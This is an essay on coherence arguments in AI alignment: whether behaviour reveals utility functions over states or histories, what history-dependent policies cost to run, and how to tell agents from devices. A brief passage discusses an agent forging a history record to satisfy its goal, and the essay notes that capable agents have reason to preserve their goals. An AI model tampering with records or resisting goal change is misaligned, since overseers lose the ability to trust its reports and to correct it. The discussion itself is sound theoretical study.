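A utility function that gives every state the same value makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Behaviour can only rule out a utility function that values some states differently from others, and only on a particular set of states. To test for such a function, we must fix the feature map φ and know the dynamics, meaning which state each action leads to. We also assume for now that we know the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations it never reaches.

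A policy is strictly optimal if its action is better than every alternative in every state. If the states under φ form an MDP and the agent has a state reward with a fixed discount factor, the optimal value Q* of each action depends only on the current state. So if an optimal agent stays in A after one history and moves after another, staying and moving must be equally good in A. A policy whose action depends on more than the current state under φ therefore can't be strictly optimal.

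### Why no reward on rooms explains constant movement

The robot that always moves has a state-based policy on any map, but no state reward on rooms makes this policy strictly optimal. Let the rooms have rewards R(A) and R(B), with γ between 0 and 1. In room A,

Q*(A, move) = R(A) + γV*(B)

Q*(A, stay) = R(A) + γV*(A)

The robot gets R(A) for the current cycle either way, so moving is better only if V*(B) > V*(A). In room B, moving is better only if V*(A) > V*(B). These can't both be true. (If the robot gets its reward for the room it is in after acting, the same proof works with R(s) + γV*(s) in place of V*(s).)

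The policy can still tie for best, but only if V*(A) equals V*(B), which requires the two rewards to be equal. If R(B) were higher, a robot in B could stay there forever, while a robot in A would first have to spend a cycle getting the lower reward.

"Always stay" fails for the same reason. It would need A to be better than B when the robot is in A, and worse when it is in B.

| What the score may depend on | Scores that make "always move" strictly optimal |
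|---|---|
| The final room only | None |
| The current room | None |
| The current room and the time | None |
| The current room and the action | 1 for moving, 0 for staying |
| The current and previous rooms | 1 if they differ, 0 if they match |

The last row shows a state reward on a finer set of states. With γ = ½, a state is worth 2 if the robot has just changed rooms and 1 if it has just stayed, so moving is always better.

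### What a single history leaves open

Suppose we see only one run, A, B, A, B, after which the process ends. A final-state utility of 1 for B and 0 for A fits this run, because the robot ended in B. If the dynamics are deterministic, a single run can never rule out a final-state utility, since we can always give the highest score to the state where the run ended.

One history can refute a state reward, because it may include choices from several states. In this run the robot moves from A and also from B, which is enough for the proof if each room has the same reward in every cycle. But if the rewards can change with time, some rewards do fit the run. For example, if the robot gets 1 for being in A at odd times and in B at even times, and 0 otherwise, it gets 1 in every cycle.

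To rule this out, we have to know what the robot would do if it started in B. It would move to A at time 2 and back to B at time 3, and so would never get any reward. By staying in B once, it could have got a reward of 1 in every later cycle. At any time when the robot could be in either room, it would move from A to B or from B to A. So being in B at the next time step would have to be both better and worse than being in A, whatever the rewards at later times. The same argument, applied to the last step, rules out utilities over the final room.

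This is counterfactual behaviour, meaning what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A tester can observe it by starting the robot several times in different rooms, or work it out from the robot's program.

### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) generalizes the argument about the last step. The setting is a deterministic MDP that ends at a fixed time. The agent's action may depend on the state and the time, and only the final state has any value. The paper proves that some policies are optimal only if every final state has the same utility, and that these are exactly the policies whose choices are inconsistent in a way that connects all the final states.

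Their proof works backwards from the end, but we can also compare final states directly. Suppose that from some state at some time, the policy leads to final state X when the agent could have reached Y. The policy can be optimal for a utility u only if

u(X) ≥ u(Y)

Conversely, if u satisfies every such inequality, the policy is optimal from every state at every time, because utility depends only on the final state.

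Suppose the agent could reach either X or Y in two situations, and its policy leads to X in one and Y in the other. Then u(X) = u(Y). If the policy does the same with Y and Z, all three must have the same utility. When such equalities connect all the final states, u must be constant. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a policy that always keeps the agent in its current state, although the agent could reach any state from any other.

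If the equalities don't connect all the final states, they divide them into two or more groups. The policy may favour one group over another, but these preferences can't form a circle, since a circle would have merged the groups. We can therefore list the groups so that the policy never favours a lower group over a higher one, and use each group's position in the list as its utility. The policy is optimal for this unequal utility.

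This part of the proof requires us to count circles of any length as inconsistencies, whereas Wentworth and Lorell define an inconsistency as a reversal between two states. An example from Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, shows why this matters. One step before the end, an agent with a cookie swaps it for a carrot when it could keep the cookie. An agent with a carrot swaps it for a pizza, and an agent with a pizza swaps it for a cookie. The agent never reverses a choice between the same two foods, but the inequalities are

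u(carrot) ≥ u(cookie), u(pizza) ≥ u(carrot), u(cookie) ≥ u(pizza)

so all three utilities must be equal. Wentworth points out that the conclusion depends on how we treat ties. If an agent always chooses at random between equally good options, then its consistent choices show strict preferences, and no utility at all fits the circle. If it may break ties however it likes, a utility that is equal for these three foods fits, and it can still assign other values to other things.

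The theorem also covers agents that are only nearly optimal. If a policy always comes within ε of the best achievable utility, a reversal between X and Y shows that their utilities differ by at most ε. These small differences can add up along a chain of reversals, as with the grains of sugar.

### Utility over specified things

The theorem requires the rewards before the end to be zero. If we can choose a reward for every step, we can make any policy optimal by rewarding whatever it does, as in Shah's indicator utility.

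Wentworth and Lorell think coherence still has content, because it is about whether a system maximizes utility over some specified things, such as the state of the world at a later time. They compare this to an electric field. Charges placed in the right positions can produce any field, so a field's shape can't show that it isn't electric. In a region without charges, however, the field must obey much stricter equations. Similarly, a policy is constrained at the steps where the agent gets no reward and acts only for the sake of something later.

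Wentworth illustrates these constraints with a game. A player has a number between 0 and 99 and ten turns in which to change it, using one of four operations each time. Only the final number earns points. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. If V(n, t) is the best score the player can reach from number n at turn t, then

V(23, 5) = the largest of V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6) and V(70, 6)

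The points earned by each final number don't appear in this equation. So if an agent chooses its moves by looking up values in a table, we can check the table for consistency without knowing the agent's goal.

Wentworth goes too far in concluding that an agent whose table fails this check doesn't maximize any utility over final states. The agent's choices depend only on which value is highest, so if we double every value for turn 6, the equation fails but the agent makes the same move from 23 as before. An inconsistent table is a reason to suspect that an agent has no utility over final states, but only its choices can show that.

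Adding a short-term reward at each step can also make any table compatible with some utility. If s′ is the state that follows s, we can set the reward for that step to V(s, t) − V(s′, t + 1), and every equation then holds.

Real agents may care about both the final state and how they reach it. A commenter on Wentworth's essay gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also wants to act with honour. Bob might refuse the quickest way out of debt because it involves a lie. If his choices fail the test for a final-state utility, we can infer that he cares about something besides the final state, but he may still care about getting out of debt.

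### Final states that record the past

keith_wynroe, a commenter on the theorem, doubted that limiting utility to final states rules out much. Whether an agent takes one path or another to the same result will usually make some difference to the final state, so a preference about paths can be rewritten as a preference about final states.

In another commenter's example, an agent always chooses Prize Room A if it entered by the front door and Prize Room B if it entered by the side door, although it can reach either room from either door. If the final state is just the room, its choices imply that the two rooms have equal utility. If the final state also includes the door used, there are four final states, and an extra 3 points for going straight explains both choices.

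Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same thread that the theorem is trivial when the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths lead to the same state. Each path is then the only way to reach its final state, so we can interpret whichever path the agent takes as an attempt to reach that state.

Knowing the whole policy doesn't help in this case. We can set a final state's utility to minus the number of times the agent departed from the policy on the way there. Wherever the agent is, following the policy adds no further departures, so the policy is strictly optimal. This is the penalty version of the indicator utility, with the penalties applied at the end.

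A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* noticed that this makes every language model coherent. Researchers who treat a language model as an agent usually take its state to be the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the end. There is then at most one way to get from one text to another, so paths never merge. The commenter found this unsatisfying and suggested looking for a different way to define states, perhaps based on the model's representation of the world.

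Byrnes notes that because the laws of physics are reversible, a preference for never using one's little finger could in principle be a preference about the exact speeds of air molecules in 2050. He calls this an irrelevant technicality, because many histories lead to what is, as far as anyone can measure, the same state. Someone who cares what a history ledger contains on January 1, 2050 could do whatever they liked for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could ever tamper with the ledger, Byrnes would count the preference as one about the course of events, with the ledger as a way of implementing it.

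We could test this by giving the agent a chance to forge the record. An agent that cares only about the record would be willing to forge it if that were easier than doing what the record is supposed to show, whereas an agent that cares about what happened would not.

A commenter in the thread agreed that Byrnes's point about paths that never merge was technically correct, but stressed that the theorem applies only to agents that can observe the whole state. No real agent can observe every molecule. To cover real agents, the theorem would have to allow for uncertainty about the current state, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their proof then fails. An uncertain robot, for example, may go from a good room to a bad one and back just to find out whether the bad one has a charger. On a map of rooms it has gone in a circle for nothing, but it has learned whether the charger is there.

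keith_wynroe and Wentworth also disagreed about what the theorem contributes to arguments about AI. Wentworth thinks that most systems maximize only utilities over things close to them in space and time, and that a system which makes and carries out long-term plans must approximately maximize a utility over things far away. This requires a notion of distance but not a list of valuable resources. keith_wynroe replied that whatever distant effects a system has, we can describe the world so that those effects count as its target. I.e. distance alone doesn't determine which states to use.

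### Ngo's traveller

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, had already raised the problem of recording the past. It discusses a traveller whom Yudkowsky had used as an example of incoherence. She pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, though she could have stayed in any of the three cities.

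Suppose the states are the three cities and each has a fixed value in dollars, whatever the traveller's wealth. Her choices then require

V(San Jose) ≥ V(San Francisco) + 50

V(Berkeley) ≥ V(San Jose) + 50

V(San Francisco) ≥ V(Berkeley) + 50

Adding these up gives 0 ≥ 150, so no values fit, not even equal ones. A traveller who was indifferent between the cities would have saved the fare. Choices that require giving something up can therefore rule out more assignments of values than choices that don't. Similarly, if our robot cared about its battery and moving used power, equal scores for the two rooms wouldn't explain its movement.

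Ngo agrees that the trip is incoherent if the states are cities, but he has three objections to drawing conclusions from this. One is that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, so the traveller may simply have changed her mind. He gives this objection little weight for very capable AI systems, since the better an agent is at achieving its goals, the more reason it has to preserve them.

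He thinks it matters more that utilities over states rule out some reasonable goals, namely those that extend over time. His example, from Shah, is a musician who wants to play a great song in full. She wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that she had played the rest, although that final state might look the same to her.

His third objection is that the traveller never returns to quite the same state. She is older, has new memories and may be sunburned. If states are complete snapshots of the world, every choice is between new outcomes, and no series of choices can show that her preferences are inconsistent. Likewise, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later need not be inconsistent, because accepting leads to a new state in which they have an ice cream and remember refusing one. We usually ignore such details, but the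 theorems allow an agent to care about them, and even about the pattern of static on a television.

So for the claim that highly optimized agents appear coherent to have content, Ngo thinks we have to classify outcomes by the features that humans consider important. We also have to exclude goals like the musician's. With these restrictions, he argues, the standard coherence arguments no longer apply, and it would be better to talk about goal-directedness and admit that the notion is subjective. (He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions of coherence, one for snapshots and one for whole trajectories, but still stood by the broad thrust of the essay.)

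Ngo's argument works against the claim that an agent is incoherent over states in general. It doesn't prevent us from showing that an agent has no utility over cities, if cities are the states in question. If the agent is a program, a tester can partly avoid the problem of memory by restoring an earlier copy before each trial, though the rest of the world will still have changed.

### When the tester doesn't know the agent's partition

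If no utility function that assigns different values to some set of states fits an agent's policy, then none fits on any coarser set, because a utility function over the coarser states is also one over the finer states. But we can't conclude anything about states finer than the ones we tested. For example, we can show that a robot that always moves between two rooms doesn't value one room over the other, but it may value change, which depends on the previous room as well as the current one.

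Even when we find states with a reward that fits the agent's behaviour, other states may work equally well. A map with only two states, "has just moved" and "has not just moved", allows a reward that fits the robot's policy without recording which room it is in. The map of current and previous rooms also allows one, and a state-action reward on rooms fits the policy too. We can't decide between these three from the robot's choices.

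It also matters how easy the test is to pass. Suppose a robot can stay in its room or move to any of nine others in one step, and its policy depends only on the room it is in. There are 10¹⁰ such policies. If reward also depends only on the room, the best action is always to go to a room with the highest reward, or stay in one. If we allow ties, every policy that leaves at least one room unchosen is optimal for some reward that differs between rooms, since we can give the unchosen room a lower reward than the others. More than 99.9% of the policies leave a room unchosen, so passing the test is almost no evidence of anything. If we don't allow ties, only ten policies pass, each of which always chooses the same room.

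*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024) turns this kind of comparison into a measure of coherence. It compares the probability of getting a policy by optimizing a randomly chosen reward with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random. In the ten-room example, a policy of going to one particular room has a probability of 1/10 if we draw each room's reward independently from the same continuous range, but only 1/10¹⁰ if we draw the policy itself. Observing this policy is therefore strong evidence that it wasn't chosen at random. But the result depends on which states the random rewards apply to. If they apply to pairs of current and previous rooms, constant movement can also count as coherent.

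Other measures require a similar choice. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how goal-directed an agent is with respect to a particular utility function, a class of utility functions or a set of variables. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a language model's moves toward a goal on a two-dimensional grid with optimal moves, and examines the model's internal representations. The researchers knew the intended goal, and they note that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents.

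A tester who has to guess the states usually has to guess the agent's beliefs as well. If the robot wrongly believes that the door locks behind it after a move, or that staying still will damage its motors, its choices may be the best available given that belief. So when a policy fails the test, the agent may have no utility over the states we chose, or it may have one but be mistaken about what its actions do. Correcting any false beliefs and repeating the test would help distinguish the two cases.

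## What does it cost to carry out a policy that depends on more than the state?

Most policies over histories are too complicated for anyone to build. One of Leike's coauthors, probably the machine learning researcher David Krueger, made this objection in a reply to Shah's essay. He agreed that coherence arguments don't imply goal-directed behaviour, but thought taking complexity into account could recover most of the conclusions Shah was criticizing.

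He argued that some policies over histories are effectively random. To follow one, an agent would need a look-up table with an action for every history, and this table would be larger than the physical universe. The AI systems that people build therefore can't follow such policies. He concluded that agents are harder to build if they aren't coherent in a more intuitive sense, which he described as closer to caring about states. He thought this amounts to putting an equivalence relation on histories (sorting them into classes), and cited Hutter's work on state aggregation.

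He also borrowed an analogy from Yudkowsky, about an agent that seems to understand mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. This agent is harder to build than it sounds, because the mistake mustn't affect its answers to 2 + 3 or 4 − 2. Shah replied that an AI system's beliefs would probably be consistent wherever people's are, but that this is quite different from having a goal.

### Counting policies

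Suppose the two-room robot observes its room in each cycle, and people sometimes carry it to the other room, so it could observe any sequence of As and Bs. Over ten cycles, there are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences after which it has to act. If its policy is deterministic, we can ignore its past actions, because they follow from its observations. After each sequence it can stay or move, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶¹⁶. Only four of them ignore everything before the latest observation: always move, always stay, go to A, and go to B.

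A full table for one of these policies takes 2,046 bits, one for each entry. Some policies have a much shorter description, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 have one more than 10 bits shorter than the table. This is because there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies but fewer than 2²⁰³⁶ binary strings shorter than 2,036 bits, and each string can describe at most one policy.

The table roughly doubles in size with every cycle. At 265 cycles it has more than 10⁸⁰ entries, and 10⁸⁰ is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A robot that makes one observation per second would need a table that large in less than four and a half minutes. Krueger is therefore right that nobody could build most of these policies.

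But the table is this large because the policy has no pattern, not because it depends on the past. Storing the history takes little memory, since 265 observations fit into 34 bytes. A black-and-white camera with 17 × 17 pixels can produce about 10⁸⁷ different images, so an arbitrary policy that reacts only to the latest image needs a larger table than the robot does for 265 cycles of history. The argument therefore also excludes most state-based policies if there are many states.

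Policies that depend on long histories are also common in practice. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025), agents built on foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) typically choose actions using an explicit record of what they have observed and done. Specialized agents more often condense the past into a fixed-size internal memory. A foundation model's description is very long, but far shorter than 10⁸⁰ bits.

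### Five costs

How expensive a policy is depends on what we count.

- Table size is the number of entries in a list that gives an action for every situation the agent could face.
- The number of memory states is how many different conditions the agent's memory must be able to be in.
- Memory bits are the storage this requires, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of memory states, rounded up.
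- Program length is the number of bits it takes to write down the rules for acting and for updating the memory.
- Running time is how long the agent takes to work out its next action.

Game theorists often measure how hard a strategy is to carry out by counting the memory states it uses. *Acceptable Strategy Profiles in Stochastic Games* (2016) calls this a common way to model a decision maker with limited computing capacity and cites examples from the 1980s. *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium* (2010) also considers the number of transitions between states. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) represents a strategy as a Turing machine, a general model of a computer, which reads the agent's observations and returns an action. The paper studies whether a winning strategy exists within a given limit on computation, and notes that the answer may depend on how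 we encode the observations.

Which policy is simpler can depend on which of these measures is used. For example, *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games* (2012) compares the smallest table of instructions for winning a game with the smallest automaton that can win it, and finds that neither is always larger.

### The smallest machine for a policy

The standard model of an agent with memory is a Mealy machine. *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* (Randour, 2025) describes it as a set of memory states, including a starting state, and two rules. One rule determines the action based on the memory state and the environment's current state, and the other updates the memory. A machine with a single memory state remembers nothing, so it acts only on the environment's current state.

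We put two histories in the same class if the policy prescribes the same actions after both, whatever the agent observes from then on. The smallest machine that can carry out the policy has one memory state for each class.

A machine that carries out the policy needs at least one memory state for each class of histories, where two histories are in the same class if the policy responds identically to all later observations after either one. If two histories left the machine in the same memory state, it would respond identically to all later observations, so those histories must be in the same class. One memory state per class is also enough. Two histories in the same class will still share a class after one more identical observation, so the next class depends only on the current class and the new observation, and the machine can use the classes as its memory states. This is the idea behind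 the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about machines that recognize patterns in strings.

*ALER* (2026) applies the idea to a reinforcement learning agent that has to remember what it observed until it reaches a junction, where the right choice depends on those observations. It proves that an agent that never makes a mistake needs at least as many memory values as there are classes, even if it uses randomness.

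Suppose the two-room robot moves every third cycle and otherwise stays. Its future actions depend only on the remainder (0, 1 or 2) when the number of cycles so far is divided by 3, so it needs three memory states.

Now suppose the agent stays put while it makes 20 observations, repeats them over the next 20 cycles by moving for each B and staying for each A, and then starts again. After the 20th observation, each of the 2²⁰ possible sequences needs its own memory state, because each requires different actions later. Including the states for partly recorded and partly repeated sequences, the policy needs 3,145,725 states. But 22 bits of memory can represent them all, and a program of a few lines can carry out the policy.

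The table shows the costs of some policies over a million cycles.

| Policy | Memory states | Memory bits | Program length | Running time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | 0 | Very short | Minimal |
| Move in every third cycle | 3 | 2 | Very short | Minimal |
| Repeat back 20 observations | 3,145,725 | 22 | Short | Short |
| Move in prime-numbered cycles | Up to 1 million | 20 | Short | Long enough to test for primes |
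| Follow a fixed random sequence | Up to 1 million | 20 | About 1 million bits | Short |

A full table of histories would have the same number of entries for all five policies, so table size can't distinguish them. The random sequence needs no more memory than the prime numbers, because the robot only has to keep count of its position, but it does need a long program, which accounts for almost all of the difficulty of carrying it out.

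Randour thinks that researchers rely too much on the number of memory states. In one of his examples, a system has to collect energy for N steps before each visit to another location. A Mealy machine needs N + 1 memory states for this, which seems like a lot if N is large, but an engineer would use a counter. If our robot has to charge its battery for 1,000 cycles before going through the door, it needs 1,001 memory states, which a 10-bit counter can represent.

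Counting memory states can also make a policy look simpler than it is. Any policy that depends only on the current state has one memory state, whether or not its actions follow a pattern. For a robot on a square grid that extends 100 squares in every direction from its charger, a table of how to get to the charger has 40,401 entries, one for each square. A decision tree can replace the table with a few tests, such as whether the charger is to the left or to the right, and the same tree works on a grid of any size. If the table's entries were random, no such tree would exist, but the policy would still have one memory state.

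Some policies need unlimited memory to work for runs of any length. *Formal Foundations for Controlled Stochastic Activity Networks* (2025) distinguishes between controllers with no memory, a finite memory, a stack and a tape. A stack is an unlimited pile from which the controller can remove only the top item, and a tape is the unlimited memory of a Turing machine. For example, a robot that records its observations until a bell rings, then repeats them in reverse order, needs a stack if the wait for the bell has no limit.

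Randomness can sometimes replace memory. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting two rooms, A and B, forever, and a hallway connects them. If the robot chooses deterministically, it needs one bit of memory in the hallway to record which room it visited last. If it tosses a coin in the hallway each time instead, it will keep returning to both rooms with probability 1. Randour uses a game with this structure to show that a random strategy with no memory can do as well as a deterministic strategy with two memory states.

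### Adding the past to the state

State augmentation can make a history-dependent policy or reward depend only on the state, but the number of states may grow quickly. Suppose a robot earns a reward only the first time it enters each of k rooms. The state then has to include the set of rooms it has visited as well as the room it is in.

There are k possibilities for the current room. The robot has visited this room, and may or may not have visited each of the other k − 1. If it can start anywhere, this gives

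k · 2^(k−1) states

With 10 rooms there are 5,120 states, and with 20 rooms there are more than 10 million. If the owner also cares about the order in which the rooms are first visited, 10 rooms need about 89 million states.

A common way to write such a reward is as a reward machine, an automaton that tracks the history and determines the reward at each step. Each node records something about the past, and the current node and the environment's state together form the augmented state. In 1996, Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove published a similar method that expresses rewards in temporal logic, a formal language that can refer to the past, and converts the problem into an ordinary MDP.

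The state can record what the agent still has to do instead of what has happened. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent a task written as an automaton. When an agent with the task "reach token 6, then token 8" gets to token 6, its task becomes "reach token 8". Adding the remaining tasks to the state makes the problem Markov again, and finding the next remaining task takes one lookup in a transition table.

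So augmentation needn't take much memory or computation while the agent is acting. The 5,120 states fit into 13 bits, and the robot only has to record each room it enters. The number of states matters more when the agent is learning. An agent that learns by counting what happens in each state, as in Hutter's set-up, has to visit every state many times, and its experience with one set of visited rooms teaches it nothing about another. An agent that can generalize across states may need much less experience.

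We can't always add a fact to the state just because it would be useful. In another forum discussion, someone suggested that an agent's preferences could depend on time if we included the current time in the state. Krueger objected that this isn't realistic, because a real agent has only an impression of the time, based on its past and current observations. A robot whose clock has stopped can't act on the true time, even though the time takes only a few bits to store.

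An agent may not need to record much of the past to do well. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that update an internal state with each new observation. The paper calls the update rule ideal if the internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict rewards and future observations. With an ideal rule, for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the internal state has the same expected reward, though it may take different actions. For example, if the robot gets a reward only for being in B, a policy of repeating back 20 observations gets no more expected reward than some policy, possibly a random one, that depends only on the current room.

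This supports a version of Krueger's argument. If remembering takes resources and an agent's reward depends on only a few of the things it could remember, we should expect the agent to ignore the rest. But this argument, like Hutter's theorems, starts from a given reward, so it doesn't show what the agent itself values.

### When the utility needs more memory than the policy

The smallest machine that carries out a policy can be much smaller than the state space of a utility that the policy maximizes. Consider a robot that goes around 10 rooms in a fixed circuit. If nobody interrupts it, it collects the reward for each first visit as quickly as possible. Its policy depends only on the current room, so it needs one memory state. The augmented process, which also records the rooms visited, has 5,120 states. The robot could use that record only if something went wrong. For example, if someone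 carried it to the far side of the circuit, it would need the record to find the quickest way to finish.

The same is true of the robot that always moves between two rooms, if its reward is for changing rooms. A reward machine whose only input is the current room needs two nodes to compute this reward, one for each possible previous room. The robot's own machine has one memory state and doesn't use its observation of the current room. We can represent this robot as having a utility over pairs of rooms, but it lacks the memory to recognize those pairs.

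*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also starts from a policy over histories and looks for a reward machine that makes it optimal. Several machines can fit the same policy, and the paper calls one minimal if it has the fewest nodes. Finding a small machine would show that a simple reward on augmented states fits the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent has anything corresponding to those nodes in its own memory.

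An agent with b bits of memory can distinguish at most 2ᵇ classes of histories, so every agent that someone could build puts an equivalence relation on histories. This relation groups histories by how the agent will act after them. That is a problem for Krueger's suggestion about equivalence relations, because the agent may not be indifferent between histories in the same class, and limits on memory don't guarantee that it has preferences at all.

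### Cheap policies without goals

Shah replied to the argument about look-up tables by saying that one could still build the twitching robot. He agreed with the broader point only to the extent that it matched his separate argument about economic efficiency.

Shah had given three examples of agents that aren't goal-directed in his sense, and they need very different amounts of computation and memory. The twitching robot can be as simple as a motor on a timer. Another agent always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", so it has to read a list of names but doesn't have to remember anything. The third follows a policy in which the action for every history was generated at random. This is the agent that Krueger's argument rules out, because it needs the full table.

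Even this agent can be replaced by one that stores no table and tosses a coin in each cycle. No history occurs twice in one run, so the original agent never uses the same table entry more than once. Any given history is therefore equally likely whether the coins are tossed during the run or beforehand to fill in the table. Randour describes a general result of this kind, Kuhn's theorem. For agents that remember everything they have observed, choosing a complete policy at random at the start is equivalent to randomizing at every step. The equivalence fails for agents with finite memory, which can toss a coin indefinitely but can't store a random table for an indefinitely long run.

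A tester could distinguish the two agents by restarting them and giving them the same observations again. The agent with the table would repeat its actions, while the agent with the coin probably wouldn't. Most random tables are impossible to build, but a simple deterministic program can pass this test too. A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of bits that looks random. Suppose a robot hashes its entire history in each cycle and moves if the first bit is 1. It can update the hash as observations arrive, so it needs less than a kilobyte of memory and a fairly short program. Its policy depends on everything it has observed, and as far as anyone knows, nobody could tell it from a random table in practice.

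The two-room robot shows that the argument still fails if we limit memory more strictly. Allowing only one memory state reduces the 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to four. "Go to A" and "go to B" are each strictly optimal for some reward on rooms, but "always move" and "always stay" are not. Those last two are also simpler to carry out by any reasonable measure, because the robot doesn't need a sensor to tell which room it is in.

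With three memory states, there are at most 6⁶ = 46,656 policies, since the machine specifies one of two actions and one of three next memory states for each combination of memory state and room. At least 64 of these policies behave differently from one another, because the robot can use any of the four simple rules in each of three cycles and then repeat the pattern. Still, only two policies are strictly optimal for a reward on rooms.

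Even a policy that maximizes a utility over states can take too much time or memory to carry out. In chess, utility depends only on the final state, and a short program could in principle play perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but the search would take far too long. A table of best moves would have to cover more than 10⁴⁰ positions. A program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order is much easier to run, but presumably has no preference about whether it wins.

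In the same exchange, Krueger wondered whether he wanted to draw a stronger conclusion, that real, general intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour given the physical limits of the world. He suggested that he and Shah might disagree about how far an agent can depart from goal-directed behaviour, and how much worse it would then perform. Judging this requires a standard of performance as well as a measure of the resources a policy uses. Resource limits alone rule out nearly all policies over histories, but they leave some of the simplest policies that can't be represented as having a utility over the given states.

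## Does simplicity distinguish pursuing a goal from following a rule?

A program that searches for a win is a far shorter description of perfect chess than a table of moves. For the robot that always moves, the rule "always move" is already about as short as a description can be. We could instead say that the robot gets a score of 1 for moving and picks the action with the highest score, but this is longer and adds no information.

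This suggests a test by which a system has a goal if a utility function plus an optimizer (a procedure that finds the best actions for that function) describes its behaviour more briefly than its policy alone does. The test follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. It also seems to rule out the indicator utility, which contains the whole policy and so saves no space.

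The difficulty is to say what counts as describing the policy alone. Let K(x) be the description length of x, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program that contains a utility function U and an optimizer can produce the policy π, so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(optimizer) + a constant

where the constant covers the instructions for combining the two. The shortest program for perfect chess may well be a search for a win. "Utility plus optimizer" is then much shorter than a table of moves, but it can't be shorter than the shortest description of the policy, because it is that description. To make the test work, we have to limit which programs count as rules, charge for running time, or change what we compare.

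### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs and outputs and works out the probability that it is an agent rather than a device. The observer describes a device with a function that gives each possible output a probability after every history, and an agent with a utility function, a model of the environment, and a probability ε that the agent doesn't take a best action.

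The observer starts with even odds between the two classes and gives each description within a class a prior probability. Let M_d be the probability that devices assign to the observed outputs, averaged over all devices according to their priors, and let M_g be the same for agents. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Simpler descriptions get higher priors. In the most general version, a description of ℓ bits has a prior proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. But Orseau and colleagues point out that, under this prior, the devices include a program that works out what any agent would do. A device description is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the corresponding agent description, as in the inequality above.

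They consider a prior that also penalizes long computations. This creates the opposite problem. Everything may look like an agent, because the prior penalizes devices for every step they compute but doesn't penalize agents for calculating their best actions. They suggest compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty on the length of the utility function. This seems ad hoc, since the theory doesn't determine how large the compensation should be.

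Their experiments avoid the problem by using small classes. A triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon, with equal priors. The devices react only to what is in front of them and to their own last action. This gives 24 situations with four possible actions in each, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Both classes allow for exceptions. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability that each class assigns to the triangle's path, so lower numbers are better. The difference between the two numbers gives the odds.

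| Path | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 3 × 10⁸ to 1 for device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 10¹¹ to 1 for device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Changes balloons halfway, if agents may switch goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 for agent |
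| The same path, if agents may not switch | 64.49 | 92.14 | 10¹² to 1 for device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

The triangle's detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The triangle still counts as an agent because no simple reactive rule leads through the maze to the blue balloon.

The other results depend more on what the classes contain. The four goals didn't include avoiding walls, so the agents couldn't explain the path of the triangle that turns at walls as an attempt to avoid them. For the random path, guessing all four actions with equal probability would have scored 138.6, which is better than either class, so the odds of 12 to 1 in favor of devices mean only that the devices predicted the path slightly less badly. The path that changes balloons is almost certainly a device's if goals are fixed, but almost certainly an agent's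 if goals can change.

The same formulas apply to the robot that always moves. Suppose it starts in A and runs for 20 cycles, and the devices can react to its current room.

| Goals that agents may have | What devices may react to | Probability that the robot is an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Being in A, or being in B | Current room | 0.003% |
| The same, or changing rooms | Current room | 66% |
| The same, or changing rooms | Nothing | 25% |

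With only the first two goals, the robot takes the best action exactly half the time, which is poor evidence that it wants to reach either room. Although the robot's behavior stays the same, adding a third goal makes it look like an agent, and removing the devices' ability to react makes it look like a device again, because the remaining rules are simpler.

### Opposite goals that are equally simple

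Even if we know that someone has goals, we may not be able to identify those goals by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) suppose we know a person's entire policy and want to find their reward function. People make systematic mistakes, so we can't assume they always choose the best action. They therefore divide an explanation into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's biases. The pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

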